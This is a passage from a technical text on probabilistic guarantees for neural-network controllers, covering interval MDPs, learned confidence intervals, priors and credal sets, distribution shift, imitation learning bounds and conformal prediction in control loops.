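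Programs can also leave the choice of a number open during a run. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) extends McIver and Morgan's calculus to choices among infinitely many values and computes formulas for the smallest and largest expected outcomes of loop-free programs with linear arithmetic.

### Interval MDPs

A Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, and a probability of reaching each next state from a given state and action. An interval MDP gives only a lower and an upper limit for each of these probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes models of this kind as a game in which an adversary, usually called nature, picks the probabilities that hurt the agent most.

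Suppose the vehicle has finitely many position classes and a fixed controller. Let F_k(s) now be the worst-case probability of leaving the lane within k steps. Then F_0 = 0, and

```
F_k(s)  =  max over μ in P(s, a) of the sum over s' of
           μ(s') · [ 1 if s' is unsafe, otherwise F_(k−1)(s') ]
```

where a is the controller's action in s. Repeating this step is called robust value iteration. If the network makes random errors, one first folds them into the transition probabilities, as the previous section did for TaxiNet.

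For intervals, the maximum is easy to find. Suppose the next state is the middle of the lane with probability 0.7 to 0.9, the edge with probability 0.1 to 0.25, and outside the lane with probability 0 to 0.02. The chance of a later failure is 0.2 from the edge and 0 from the middle. In the worst case, each state first gets its lower limit, which uses up 0.8. The remaining 0.2 goes to the worst states first, with 0.02 for leaving the lane, 0.15 for the edge, and 0.03 for the middle. The edge then has probability 0.25, so the failure probability is 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.07.

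As an interval MDP, the coin program has a starting state, a state after heads and a state after tails. Nature picks a bias in each, so the result is 0.40 to 0.60. The range is this wide because "after heads" and "after tails" are different states, and the model does not require the same coin to be used in both. Letting a state's bias change between visits would not widen the range, because the program visits each state at most once. *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (2018) distinguishes these two readings of the intervals: either each state keeps the same distribution forever, or the distribution may change at every visit. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves that both readings give the same limits on the probability of ever reaching a given set of states.

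The bound is safe because nature's options include using the same bias everywhere, and so always include the true situation. The bound also holds if the bias drifts during the run or depends on earlier results, as long as it stays within the interval.

How much the interval MDP loosens the bounds depends on the property. For ten flips that alternate strictly between heads and tails, a single coin gives a probability of at most 0.002, while the interval MDP allows up to 0.010. For other properties, the bounds are the same. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, describe a robot that tries to advance twice and succeeds each time with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The probability that it reaches its goal is 0.36 to 0.81 under every reading, because a lower success rate always makes reaching the goal less likely. The probability that it gets stuck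 halfway is 0.18 to 0.48 if the rate is the same both times, but 0.15 to 0.60 in an interval MDP.

Engineers accept this looseness because it makes the calculation possible. An uncertainty set is called rectangular if the transition probabilities in one state can be chosen independently of those in the others, so a set that forces the same bias on two states is not rectangular. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that rectangular sets are the only ones that step-by-step methods such as robust value iteration can handle in full generality.

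### Learning the intervals

To learn an interval MDP, one counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and uses the counts to compute a confidence interval for every transition probability. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard method, which divides the total allowed failure probability δ equally among the intervals. By the union bound, the true transition probabilities then all lie within their intervals with probability at least 1 − δ. If an action never occurred in a state in the data, its transition probabilities from that state get the interval from 0 to 1.

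The number of samples each transition needs grows slowly as δ is split among more transitions. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an interval of half-width √(ln(2/γ) / 2N) from N samples, with failure probability γ. Learning one coin's bias to within 0.1 with γ = 0.001 takes about 380 flips. If the coin is one of a million transitions that share δ = 0.001 equally, it takes about 1,070. A big model needs more data mainly because each of its states and actions needs its own samples.

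As in the previous section, δ stays outside the program logic, and robust value iteration gives the index β for the run. The intervals do not depend on the controller or the property, so engineers may change either after seeing the data without lowering the confidence level. The same is not true of retraining the network if its errors are part of the transition probabilities.

The intervals account for sampling error, but not for a state description that leaves out something important. TaxiNet, for example, did far better on bright images than on dark ones. With enough images from a mixture of the two, the learned interval for its accuracy would be narrow and contain neither the bright rate nor the dark one. Even a worst-case analysis that let the rate vary within the interval at every step would then miss how badly the network does at night. Adding lighting to the state would fix this, as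 would widening the interval until it covers both conditions.

### Transitions that share parameters

When the same unknown quantity affects many transitions, treating them separately wastes data. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that receives its commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, a command gets through with probability

```
v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂
```

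where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known for each position, and the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere. This is a parametric MDP, which uses formulas in place of numbers.

Suppose the data show that (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 lies between 0.68 and 0.72, and that 0.9θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ lies between 0.78 and 0.82. At a third position, which the rover has never visited, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Since 0.7θ₁ + 0.3θ₂ is the average of the other two expressions, it must lie between 0.73 and 0.77. Ordinary interval learning would use the interval from 0 to 1 for this unvisited position.

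Schnitzer and colleagues turn every learned interval into a constraint of this kind and keep the parameter values that satisfy all of them. Finding the best controller for the resulting model is NP-hard in general, because the shared parameters make nature's choices in different states depend on each other. They therefore compute the smallest and largest value of each formula over the remaining parameter values and use these as the bounds in an ordinary interval MDP. Nature may again pick different parameters in different states, but the intervals are tighter. For the coin, narrowing the interval to between 0.49 and 0.51 would narrow the range for two flips to the same interval.

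They tested this on a rover model with 191,868 states, about a million transitions and six unknown parameters. Both methods used the same 100,000 simulated trajectories and 99.9% confidence to bound the success probability of the controller that is optimal in the true model. Ordinary intervals gave bounds of 0 and 0.797, even though this baseline already pooled data from transitions with identical formulas. The tighter intervals gave bounds of 0.488 and 0.515, and computing time rose only from 92 to 115 seconds. An even more precise version, which keeps the parameters consistent within each state and action, did not finish within two hours.

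The improvement depends on knowing the formulas, which nobody has for a camera image. If no parameter values satisfy all the constraints, the data are inconsistent with the assumed formulas. When the formulas are correct, this happens with probability at most δ. But wrong formulas can also pass this check, especially when there are few data and the intervals are wide.

### A prior over world models

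A prior makes the unknown parameter a random draw at the start of the program:

```
θ ~ prior;   run the loop with world model W_θ
```

If F(θ) is the failure probability under W_θ, the index for the whole program is the average of F(θ) over the prior. A proof with error credits can work with this average directly, by assigning more credit to the worse values of θ. In aHL, one picks a set G of acceptable values and proves two triples:

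```
⊢_η       θ ~ prior               :  true  ⟹  θ in G
⊢_β       run with W_θ            :  θ in G and safe(s)  ⟹  ok
⊢_(η+β)   both in sequence        :  safe(s)  ⟹  ok
```

After collecting data, one replaces the prior with the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. Because the program itself draws θ, the index then includes the uncertainty that δ represented outside the proof.

If a condition stays fixed throughout a run, the program has to draw it once, before the loop. Redrawing it at every step can make a bound far too low or far too high. Suppose a camera has a 1% chance of being misaligned for the whole run, and its estimates are all wrong if it is misaligned and all right if it isn't. Suppose also that the vehicle leaves its lane only after three wrong estimates in a row. Over 100 steps, the vehicle fails with probability 1%, but a program that redraws the camera's condition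 at every step gives about 1 in 10,000. If a single wrong estimate were enough to make the vehicle leave its lane, the correct answer would still be 1%, but redrawing would give 63%.

Averaging several candidate world models into one and drawing each step from the average has the same effect, because it treats uncertainty about a fixed quantity as independent noise at every step. A step-by-step calculation is correct only if it updates the distribution after each result. In the coin example, heads on the first flip raises the expected bias from 0.50 to 0.5067, so the second flip comes up tails with probability 0.4933, as in the table.

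One argument for priors is that they use information that a worst-case analysis ignores. In the previous section, a network passed 69,075 tests without an error, and the proof concluded with 99.9% confidence that the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 calls is at most 10%. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on the error rate, the same data give a probability of 1.4%, with no need for a separate confidence statement. The worst-case range can also be too wide to act on, like the rover's range from 0 to 0.797. However, sharing parameters made that range less than 0.03 wide without any prior, so a wide range may only mean that the model left out known structure.

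A prior is easiest to defend when θ really is drawn at random. Each vehicle in a fleet has its own camera alignment, for example, and each delivery drone meets its own wind conditions. In *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023), each environment's parameters are drawn once from a possibly unknown distribution, and the certificate bounds the probability that a controller meets its specification in a newly drawn environment. The paper calls the usual rectangularity assumptions overly conservative. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also handles sampled environments whose parameters are unknown, by learning an interval MDP for each from its trajectories. Such certificates apply to a random member of the fleet, though, and guarantee little about one particular vehicle with a bad camera.

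The main objection is that nobody drew the road's friction or the network's error rate from a uniform distribution, so the index depends on an assumption that the data may be unable to test. For rare failures, the choice of prior can change the result by orders of magnitude. Suppose a second engineer assigns a 50% prior probability to the network being perfect and spreads the rest uniformly. After the same 69,075 tests, the failure probability for the 1,000 calls is 2 in 10 million, about 69,000 times lower than under the uniform prior. Both priors are compatible with the test results, and more tests will not bring the two answers together unless an error turns up.

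A Bayesian can reply that worst-case methods also rest on judgement, such as which formulas or states to include, and that with a prior the assumptions are at least explicit. One can also repeat the calculation with several priors and report the highest failure probability. The premise then contains a set of distributions, so the logic needs rules for working with sets.

### Credal sets and named choices

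A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, so it contains every mixture of its members. All of them count as possible, and none as more likely than the others. Liell-Cock and Staton use the economist Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer to bet on red. A single distribution cannot justify preferring red to both green and blue, because green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3, but their probabilities must add up to 2/3. In the credal set, red has probability exactly 1/3, and green and blue each range from 0 to 2/3. A program's failure index is its upper probability of failure, which is the largest that any distribution in the set gives.

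Combining programs creates difficulties. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, consider a program that flips a fair coin. On heads, an unknown choice decides between red and green, and on tails, an unknown choice decides between red and blue. If both cases use the same choice, the program either always returns red, returns green or blue with equal probability, or follows a mixture of these two distributions. If the choices are separate, it can also return red or blue with equal probability, which is impossible with a single choice.

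Two ordinary rules for rewriting programs don't preserve this difference. One lets us swap two lines if neither uses the other's result, and the other lets us move a command in front of a conditional if both branches begin with it. Liell-Cock and Staton show that these rules, together with adding or deleting unused lines, transform the first program into the second. The usual semantics, which assigns each program a convex set of distributions, distinguishes the two programs only because swapping such lines is not valid in it. A proof assistant or compiler that swaps two seemingly independent lines could therefore change the failure bound.

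Their repair is to give each unknown choice a name. With names A, a program that returns a value in X is a function

```
(assignments of true or false to the names in A)  →  (distributions over X)
```

Two choices with the same name always have the same outcome, and choices with different names may differ. Both rewriting rules are then valid, and the two colour programs stay different because one has a single name and the other has two. Taking all mixtures of the distributions that the function returns recovers a credal set.

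Liell-Cock and Staton prove that combining programs in this way never gives a larger credal set than combining the sets themselves, and sometimes gives a smaller one. When we combine sets step by step, the choice can differ for each intermediate result, as it can when the adversary sees the first flip. With names, the choice is the same for every intermediate result unless the program specifies otherwise. Liell-Cock and Staton also prove that the theory is maximal, meaning that no further programs can count as equal without losing either the link to convex sets or one of the rewriting rules.

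Liell-Cock and Staton's 2026 paper implements the idea as a small language inside Haskell. The command `interval` flips a coin whose bias lies between two limits. In our example, two calls with different names give a range of 0.48 to 0.52. Getting 0.40 to 0.60 requires the second call to use one name after heads and another after tails. Using the same name twice in sequence is an error, because it could mean either reusing one result or drawing again with the same bias.

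For a single unknown bias, the program has to make the choice once and use it for both flips:

```
b ← knight(a)                      unknown choice with the name a
p ← if b then 0.6 else 0.4
x ← flip(p);  y ← flip(p)
```

This program gives exactly 0.48 as the probability that the flips differ, instead of 0.48 to 0.50, because the probability is 0.48 whether b is true or false, and therefore also for every mixture of the two cases. Mixing the ends of the interval covers every bias in between for one flip, but not for two flips with a common bias. A proof based on this program would be wrong about a fair coin. Adding 0.5 as a third option for p restores the upper limit of 0.50. In general, one needs a fine grid of values for p and an allowance for the gaps between them.

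To compute exact limits, the implementation tries every combination of true and false for the named choices, so k names require 2ᵏ calculations. A faster method carries intervals through a single calculation but does not track which choices are the same. In the colour program with one name, suppose red scores 0, green 10 and blue −10. The expected score is always 0, but the faster method returns −5 to 5. This interval is safe because it contains the true value, but it is wider than necessary for the same reason as in an interval MDP.

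The 2024 theory covers finite sets of outcomes and does not yet include loops, which could make an unlimited number of unknown choices. The vehicle's loop has a fixed length T, so one can write it out as T copies of its body. If the unknown choice gets a new name in each copy, a run of 10,000 steps has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If the unknown quantity is the same at every step, the program can choose it once before the loop, and the number of combinations no longer depends on the run's length.

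## A certificate sampled in one environment and used in another

The guarantees for TaxiNet and for the learned world model hold in the environment that supplied the data. Engineers often want to run the same system under other conditions, such as with a different camera or in worse weather. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines a guarantee for the original environment E with a statistical check on whether it still applies in a new environment E′.

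### A guarantee for the original environment

Peper and colleagues' main example is the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. One network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture, and a second network chooses the action. They divide the possible positions and velocities into 1,008 tiles and take 100 pictures with the car in each tile. They sort the estimation errors in each tile into 11 bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each bin. Together with the car's equations of motion, the intervals form an interval MDP with about 23,000 transitions. A model checker then finds the lowest success probability that the intervals allow.

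The guarantee has two nested probabilities:

```
P over training data [ P over runs in E [ run succeeds ] ≥ 1 − β ]  ≥  1 − δ
```

The inner probability gives the failure index β. The outer probability is over the data, so δ (α in the paper) stays outside the program logic.

For a car at position 0.2 with velocity 0.07, the bound on the probability of reaching position 0.45 within 200 steps is 0.9991. At that speed the goal is about four steps away, so the result doesn't cover the difficult part of the task.

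The bounds also depend heavily on tile size. In a simpler simulation, an agent walks to a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. The bound on its success probability is 0.067 with tiles of side 0.8, 0.695 with side 0.75, and 0.9998 with side 0.5. The agent is the same each time, so the low bounds come from the coarse models.

### Intervals for one tile and for all tiles

The algorithm divides δ by the number of estimate bins, so the 11 intervals of one tile all contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − δ. But the guarantee requires this for all 1,008 tiles at once. At δ = 0.05 per tile, the union bound on the probability that some interval misses is 1,008 × 0.05, or about 50, which is vacuous because it exceeds 1. Clopper–Pearson intervals usually miss less often than their stated rate, so the actual probability is lower than this calculation suggests, but the paper gives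 no bound for it. The proof in the appendix derives the guarantee by assuming that the whole model contains the true system with confidence 1 − δ.

The usual repair, dividing δ among all 1,008 × 11 = 11,088 intervals in the model, takes little extra sampling. For an error bin that never occurred in 100 pictures, it raises the upper limit on the bin's probability from 5.9% to 12.2%. Taking 214 pictures per tile brings the limit back to 5.9%. The algorithm as printed computes intervals only for bins that did occur. If the model assigns the other bins zero probability, it can leave out errors that happen up to 5.9% of the time.

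Two other steps need support. The algorithm works out where the car can go from a tile by trying only the extreme positions, velocities and estimates, but a neural controller may choose a different action for an estimate in between. Peper and colleagues report that their models covered every real trajectory they checked, which is good evidence but not a proof. The theorem also assumes that the training data come from complete runs in E, whereas the experiments placed the car in each tile. In real runs, the car may be near one edge of a tile more often, as with TaxiNet's position classes.

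### Checking the new environment

To test whether the model still fits E′, Peper and colleagues collect new runs there and count the estimation errors in each tile. They start from a uniform prior over the bin probabilities, update it with the counts, and draw many samples from the posterior. The share of samples that fall inside the old intervals is the tile's confidence. The confidence for the whole system, written 1 − γ, is the median over all tiles. If 1 − γ is high enough, they carry the old bound β over to E′. The original δ no longer matters, because the bound holds in E′ whenever the intervals fit E′, even if they did not fit E.

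They tested this on the agent that walks to a waypoint, using 1,000 runs per environment:

| Environment | Number of datasets | Actual success rate | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 4 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| estimates biased by 2.45 to 3.00 units | 10 | 51% down to 2.5% | 0.00 |

The separation is perfect, but the biases are large for an agent that has to come within 2 units of its goal. Peper and colleagues left out biases between 0 and 2.45 because they could not clearly label those environments as inside or outside the model. For the mountain car, the new data came from pictures with the same noise level as the training data.

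The median hides failures in up to half of the tiles. Suppose low sun blinds the lane-keeping vehicle's camera at one bend, which corresponds to one of the 1,008 tiles, and every run passes through that bend. Every run may then fail, but the median barely changes. Peper and colleagues consider the minimum instead, but tiles with few data points make it very low even when the model fits. They suggest focusing future checks on the tiles that most affect the verification result.

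The theorem requires all tiles to fit simultaneously, so even the minimum confidence across tiles is too high an estimate. When the tiles have independent posteriors, the joint confidence is the product of the individual confidences. If each of 1,008 tiles had a confidence of 0.78, their product would be about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A joint confidence of 0.95 requires about 0.99995 per tile.

### What the Bayesian confidence means

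The proof supports the conclusion that, given the validation data and the prior, E′ is safe enough with posterior probability at least 1 − γ. The paper instead states this guarantee as a probability over the validation data, in the same form as the one for E. A frequentist confidence of 1 − δ means that the check would be wrong in at most a fraction δ of repetitions, whatever E′ is really like. The posterior probability does not imply the corresponding bound of γ.

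The prior strongly influences the posterior here. A uniform prior over 11 bins assigns a probability of only 10⁻²⁰ to a network that hits the correct bin more than 99% of the time. Suppose a network gets all 100 training pictures in a tile right, so that the interval for the correct bin is 0.941 to 1 at δ = 0.05. If it also gets all 100 validation pictures right, the posterior still puts only 12% of its probability inside that interval. If it gets all of 1,000 validation pictures right, the posterior puts more than 99.9% there.

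A frequentist alternative is to compute new intervals from the data in E′ and check that each one lies inside the old one. This usually takes more data than the original model, because the new intervals must be narrower. If only the success rate from one starting distribution matters, statistical model checking is enough. In the unchanged environment, all 1,000 runs succeeded, which gives a 99% confidence interval from 0.9947 to 1, whereas the model checker's lower bound was 0.58. The interval MDP is still useful for other starting tiles and controllers.

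### Converting an error level

Often the engineer has only an error level ε, measured under a sampling distribution D, and wants a failure index for inputs from the induced distribution Q. Let B again be the set of inputs on which the network is wrong, so that D gives B probability at most ε. Three kinds of knowledge about Q allow a conversion:

| What one knows about Q | Bound on the probability of B under Q | With ε = 0.0001 |
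|---|---|---|
| every event is at most L times as likely as under D | L · ε | 0.005 for L = 50 |
| the total variation distance from D is at most t | ε + t | 0.0101 for t = 0.01 |
| Q is D restricted to a cell of probability m | ε / m | 0.005 for m = 0.02 |

The first row follows from applying the condition to the event B. The smallest such L is the maximum density ratio between the two distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so the probability of B can increase by at most t. In the last row, the worst case is that all of B lies inside the cell, and dividing the probability of B by m then gives its conditional probability. This is the density-ratio rule with L = 1/m.

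In the total variation example, 99% of the final bound comes from t, so even a certificate with ε = 0 would barely change the result. The conversion is useful only if t is about as small as ε. Showing that two distributions of images are this close is usually harder than testing the network again.

The rule for cells shows why an average error rate only weakly limits the error at individual states. If D makes 1,008 tiles equally likely, an overall error level of 0.0001 guarantees only that the error in any one tile is at most about 0.10. For the foggy images in the first section, where m and ε were both 0.001, the rule gives a bound of 1, which is correct.

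A density ratio may be moderate on most inputs and huge on a few. If it is at most L except on a set with probability η under Q, the bound is Lε + η. Suppose the test vehicle's lateral position was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and the deployed vehicle's has the same spread but is centred 10 centimetres further to the left. The ratio grows without limit towards the left, but it stays below 10 except with probability 7 in a million under Q, so the bound is about 0.001. The total variation distance is 0.20, which would give a bound of 0.20. The exact worst case is 0.0006, calculated with the formula used in randomized smoothing for how much probability a set can gain when a Gaussian shifts.

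These conversions leave δ unchanged, because they assume only that the certificate is true. If the engineer estimates L or t from data, that estimate has its own probability of being wrong.

Total variation is more useful for errors in the world model. Suppose that from every state, the distribution of the real road's next draw is within total variation distance t of W(s, a). These distances add up over T steps, so a failure index of β for the program becomes β + T·t for the real vehicle. Over 10,000 steps, t must be at most one in a million to add no more than 0.01 to the index. Relational program logics, which compare two programs, support this kind of calculation. *Differentially Private Bayesian Programming* (2016) builds the addition into a type system for a family of distances that includes total variation. *Divergences on Monads for Relational Program Logics* (2022) gives a general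 theory for such logics.

### Inputs that the data never covered

Suppose D contains only daytime images and 30% of the images in Q show dusk. The density ratio is then infinite and the total variation distance is at least 0.3. Two networks that agree on daytime images have the same error rate under D, even if one is wrong on every dusk image and the other is right on all of them. The certificate alone therefore cannot imply a bound below 0.3 on the error rate under Q.

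With camera images, the total variation distance can be 1 even after a harmless change. If a pixel in the new camera is dead and always black, and that pixel was never fully black in the test images, then no new image could have come from D. The distance is then 1, although the network may work as well as before. Peper and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing estimation errors instead of images, so a dead pixel matters only if it changes the estimates. However, their method requires the true position for every new image.

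### How a loop shifts its own inputs

The induced distribution can differ from D even if the road, the weather and the camera stay the same. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings of the expert's runs. Suppose the network disagrees with the expert at an average rate ε on the states in such recordings. After the network's first mistake, the vehicle may reach places where the expert never drove, and the network may then be wrong at every remaining step.

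*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derived the classic bound for this situation. As restated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), if each step costs between 0 and 1, the network's expected total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The second paper also notes that some problems do show this quadratic growth.

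*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and in the worst case all T − t + 1 steps from t onward are mistakes. For ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, summing over t gives about 48 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the inputs had stayed like the expert's.

A failure index does not have to grow this quickly, because it counts a ruined run only once. As long as the network has made no mistake, its run is identical to one the expert could have produced with the same random draws. By the union bound, the network disagrees with the expert somewhere along an expert run with probability at most Tε. If the expert's runs fail with probability β_expert, the network's runs therefore fail with probability at most

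```
β_expert + T · ε
```

For the figures above, this adds 0.1. Cryptographers call this type of argument the fundamental lemma of game-playing, and Barthe and colleagues use it in one of their Ellora examples. The quadratic bound is larger because it multiplies the probability of a mistake, Tε, by up to T ruined steps.

The linear bound requires that the recordings come from the same loop with the expert in control, and that any difference between the network's action and the expert's counts as a mistake. If estimates only have to be within half a metre, small errors can push the vehicle away from the expert's path without any of them counting as a mistake. The argument therefore works best when there are few possible actions, such as "left", "straight" and "right".

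Data gathered under the network's own control can improve the bound. Ross and colleagues proved that if the network disagrees with the expert at rate ε on the states it visits itself, its cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the cost is 1 for leaving the lane and 0 otherwise, u is at most 1. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at least 99% of the time, u would be at most 0.01, and the 1,000 steps would add at most 0.001 instead of 0.1.

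Their algorithm, DAgger, collects such data in rounds. It first trains a network on the expert's runs. It then runs the network, asks the expert for the correct action in each state the network reached, adds these examples to the dataset and retrains. Finally, it keeps the network that performs best in validation. Earlier, Ross and Bagnell proposed methods that move gradually from the expert's policy to the learned one.

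DAgger's theoretical guarantee is not a usable premise. It says that after about T rounds, one of the trained networks has an error rate within a term of order 1/T of the best possible network's error rate on the collected data. Over T steps, this term adds up to a constant, which is small next to a cost that can reach T but can be too large for a failure index, which has to stay below 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, asking the expert during training works no better than copying recordings of the expert. So the engineer still has to freeze the final network and test it on fresh runs of the loop, with the expert labelling the states it reaches.

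### Preconditions on distributions

The precondition for a converted error level concerns the distribution of the inputs, so aHL cannot express it. In Ellora, with the example L = 50, the triple for the network call is

```
{ for every w:  Pr[(s, o) = w] ≤ 50 · D(w) }
    est ← net(o)
{ Pr[not good] ≤ 0.005 }
```

Ellora can also calculate the weakest precondition, which is that (s, o) lies in B with probability at most 0.005. But nobody knows which images belong to B. The condition on the density ratio doesn't involve B, and together with the certificate it implies the weakest precondition.

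To use this triple in the vehicle's loop, we need a condition that every pass preserves. Suppose that a good estimate always keeps the vehicle in its lane. After i passes, the condition could be

```
Pr[not ok] ≤ i · 0.005
and for every w:  Pr[ok and (s, o) = w] ≤ 50 · D(w)
```

The second line includes "ok" so that the proof doesn't have to condition on the vehicle's survival so far. Conditioning would restrict the distribution to a cell and require another division. The loop runs a fixed number of times, so Ellora allows a different condition for each pass, and the ratio may change too. If the ratio starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each pass, the failure bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

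The proof must still show that the draw from W preserves the second line. It does if, for every state and action, W(s, a) gives every w at most 50 times its probability under D. This condition is as strict as the corresponding aHL premise, and the first section's persistent fog violates it. In Ellora, the inequality only has to hold on average over the states the loop may be in. If fog is equally common at every step and the vehicle's actions don't affect the weather, the average probability of fog stays at 0.001, as in D, so fog does not raise the ratio.

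Other recent logics also have preconditions on distributions. *Probabilistic Concurrent Reasoning in Outcome Logic* (2024) uses assertions that assign probabilities only to certain sets of memories, which suits data that give error rates for tiles but not for single images. In *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic*, a valid triple also implies that the program terminates with probability 1. With any of these logics, someone still has to bound how far the loop's inputs can drift from the test data.

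## Conformal prediction sets in a control loop

The vehicle's network returns a single position estimate. Conformal prediction turns it into a range and guarantees how often such ranges contain the true position. Most certificates in earlier sections fixed a tolerance, such as half a metre, and bounded how often the network exceeds it. In conformal prediction, the engineer fixes the acceptable failure rate and the data determine the tolerance.

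### From scores to a prediction set

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey the method's uses in control. They rely on the split version, which keeps training data and calibration data apart. For the vehicle, it works as follows:

1. Train the network and freeze it.
2. Take K fresh examples, each an image o with its true position s, and compute a score for each. The score measures how wrong the network is, here |net(o) − s|.
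3. Choose a target miss rate α and sort the scores. Let C be the p-th smallest score, where p is (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, return the interval from net(o) − C to net(o) + C.

With K = 1,000 and α = 0.05, C is the 951st smallest score.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. It assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution D are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 scores, so it is one of the 951 smallest with probability at least 951/1001, just over 95%. The proof uses no facts about the network, so the same guarantee holds for a bad network, but with wider intervals.

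If p is greater than K, the method returns an infinite interval. A finite interval requires at least (1 − α)/α calibration examples, which is 19 for a miss rate of 5%. The network's share of the vehicle's failure budget is 5 in 10 million per step, which requires at least 1,999,999 examples. With exactly that many, C is the largest error among them.

### What the coverage probability averages over

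Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true value. In the argument above, this probability is over all 1,001 draws, including the calibration data. Statisticians call it marginal coverage. To check it by experiment, one would have to collect a new calibration set for every test image. The corresponding triple therefore includes the calibration:

```
⊢_α   data ~ Dᴷ;  C ← quantile(data);  (s, o) ~ D;  est ← net(o)
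      :  true  ⟹  |est − s| ≤ C
```

A proof with error credits can derive this triple by starting with α credits and distributing them over the calibration draw so that the credit for each possible C equals its miss rate. aHL does not allow this because its index is constant.

The vehicle, however, ships with one particular C, whose true coverage is fixed. Across calibration sets, this coverage follows a Beta distribution if the scores have a continuous distribution. For 1,000 calibration examples and a 95% target, the parameters are 951 and 50, so the mean is 95.0% and the standard deviation is 0.69 percentage points. Nearly half of all calibration sets produce a C that covers less than 95% of new examples, and about 8% produce one that covers less than 94%.

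A calibration-conditional guarantee accounts for this variation by ensuring that, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, C covers at least a share 1 − α of new examples. Choosing a slightly larger score as the threshold provides this guarantee. A simple correction described by Lindemann and colleagues raises the quantile level by √(ln(1/δ)/2K). For δ = 0.01, this selects the 999th smallest of the 1,000 scores, while an exact calculation with the Beta distribution allows the 966th. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, keep the original threshold and lower the guaranteed coverage instead. The 951st score then guarantees 93.3% coverage at the same confidence.

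The calibration-conditional version can serve as a premise:

```
⊢_0.05   (s, o) ~ D;  est ← net(o)  :  true  ⟹  |est − s| ≤ C
```

As with Clopper–Pearson limits, δ stays outside the logic. If an engineer fixes a tolerance in advance and the network exceeds it on 34 of 1,000 test images, the Clopper–Pearson limit gives the same guarantee as conformal prediction, a 5% error level with 99% confidence. Conformal prediction also lets the engineer set the tolerance using those same images.

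Neither version of the guarantee holds for each individual state. Like the errors on foggy images in the first section, the misses of a 95% set may all fall on one kind of image. Lindemann and colleagues note that coverage cannot be guaranteed for each individual input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. The calibration set almost never contains the vehicle's current camera image, so it cannot rule out a miss on that image. With a few position classes, as for TaxiNet, one can calibrate each class separately, but the guarantee still averages over the images within a class.

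### Running the program on prediction sets

Once the network returns a set, the later lines of the program have to compute with sets. The compositional method of Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024) runs the whole program on prediction sets instead of single values, a technique called abstract interpretation.

Suppose one network estimates the distance to the car ahead as 30 ± 2 metres and another estimates the vehicle's speed as 10 ± 1 metres per second, each with a miss rate of 1%. The program divides the distance interval by the speed interval to get the time gap, which lies between 28/11 and 32/9, or about 2.5 to 3.6 seconds. This output interval contains the true gap whenever both input intervals contain the true values, so by the union bound it misses with probability at most 2%. If the next line brakes whenever the gap is below 3 seconds, both branches are possible, so the result is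 a set containing "brake" and "don't brake".

This is an instance of the aHL sequence rule. The draws that supply the networks' inputs have nonzero indices, and the set computations that follow have index 0. An engineer can calibrate each network once and use it in several programs, without collecting new data for each program as a whole. But the guarantee only relates the output to what the program would compute from the true values. A separate proof is needed to show that braking at that point keeps the vehicle safe.

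The sets also tend to be wider than necessary, like the interval bounds for the tiny ReLU network. Each network must receive inputs from the distribution used to calibrate it, so if one network crops the image for another, the engineer has to calibrate the second on crops from the first.

### One score for a whole run

In a control loop, the network makes T estimates, and the errors must stay within bounds at all of them. Suppose T = 10,000, the total failure probability is 1%, and the calibration data are recordings of complete runs. If we calibrate each step separately and split the failure probability equally using the union bound, each step can have a miss rate of one in a million. Getting a finite bound at that rate requires at least 999,999 runs. At 17 minutes per run, that is about 32 years of driving.

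The alternative is to score each run by its largest estimation error. Each run then counts as one draw, and a finite bound at a 1% miss rate needs only 99 runs, or 28 hours of driving. A calibration-conditional guarantee with 99% confidence needs 459 runs. Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, so persistent fog doesn't invalidate the guarantee as long as it is as common in the calibration runs as on the road.

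This guarantee enters the proof through aHL's conjunction rule. Let D₀ be the distribution of starting states:

```
⊢_α   s ~ D₀; run   :  true  ⟹  every estimate was within C
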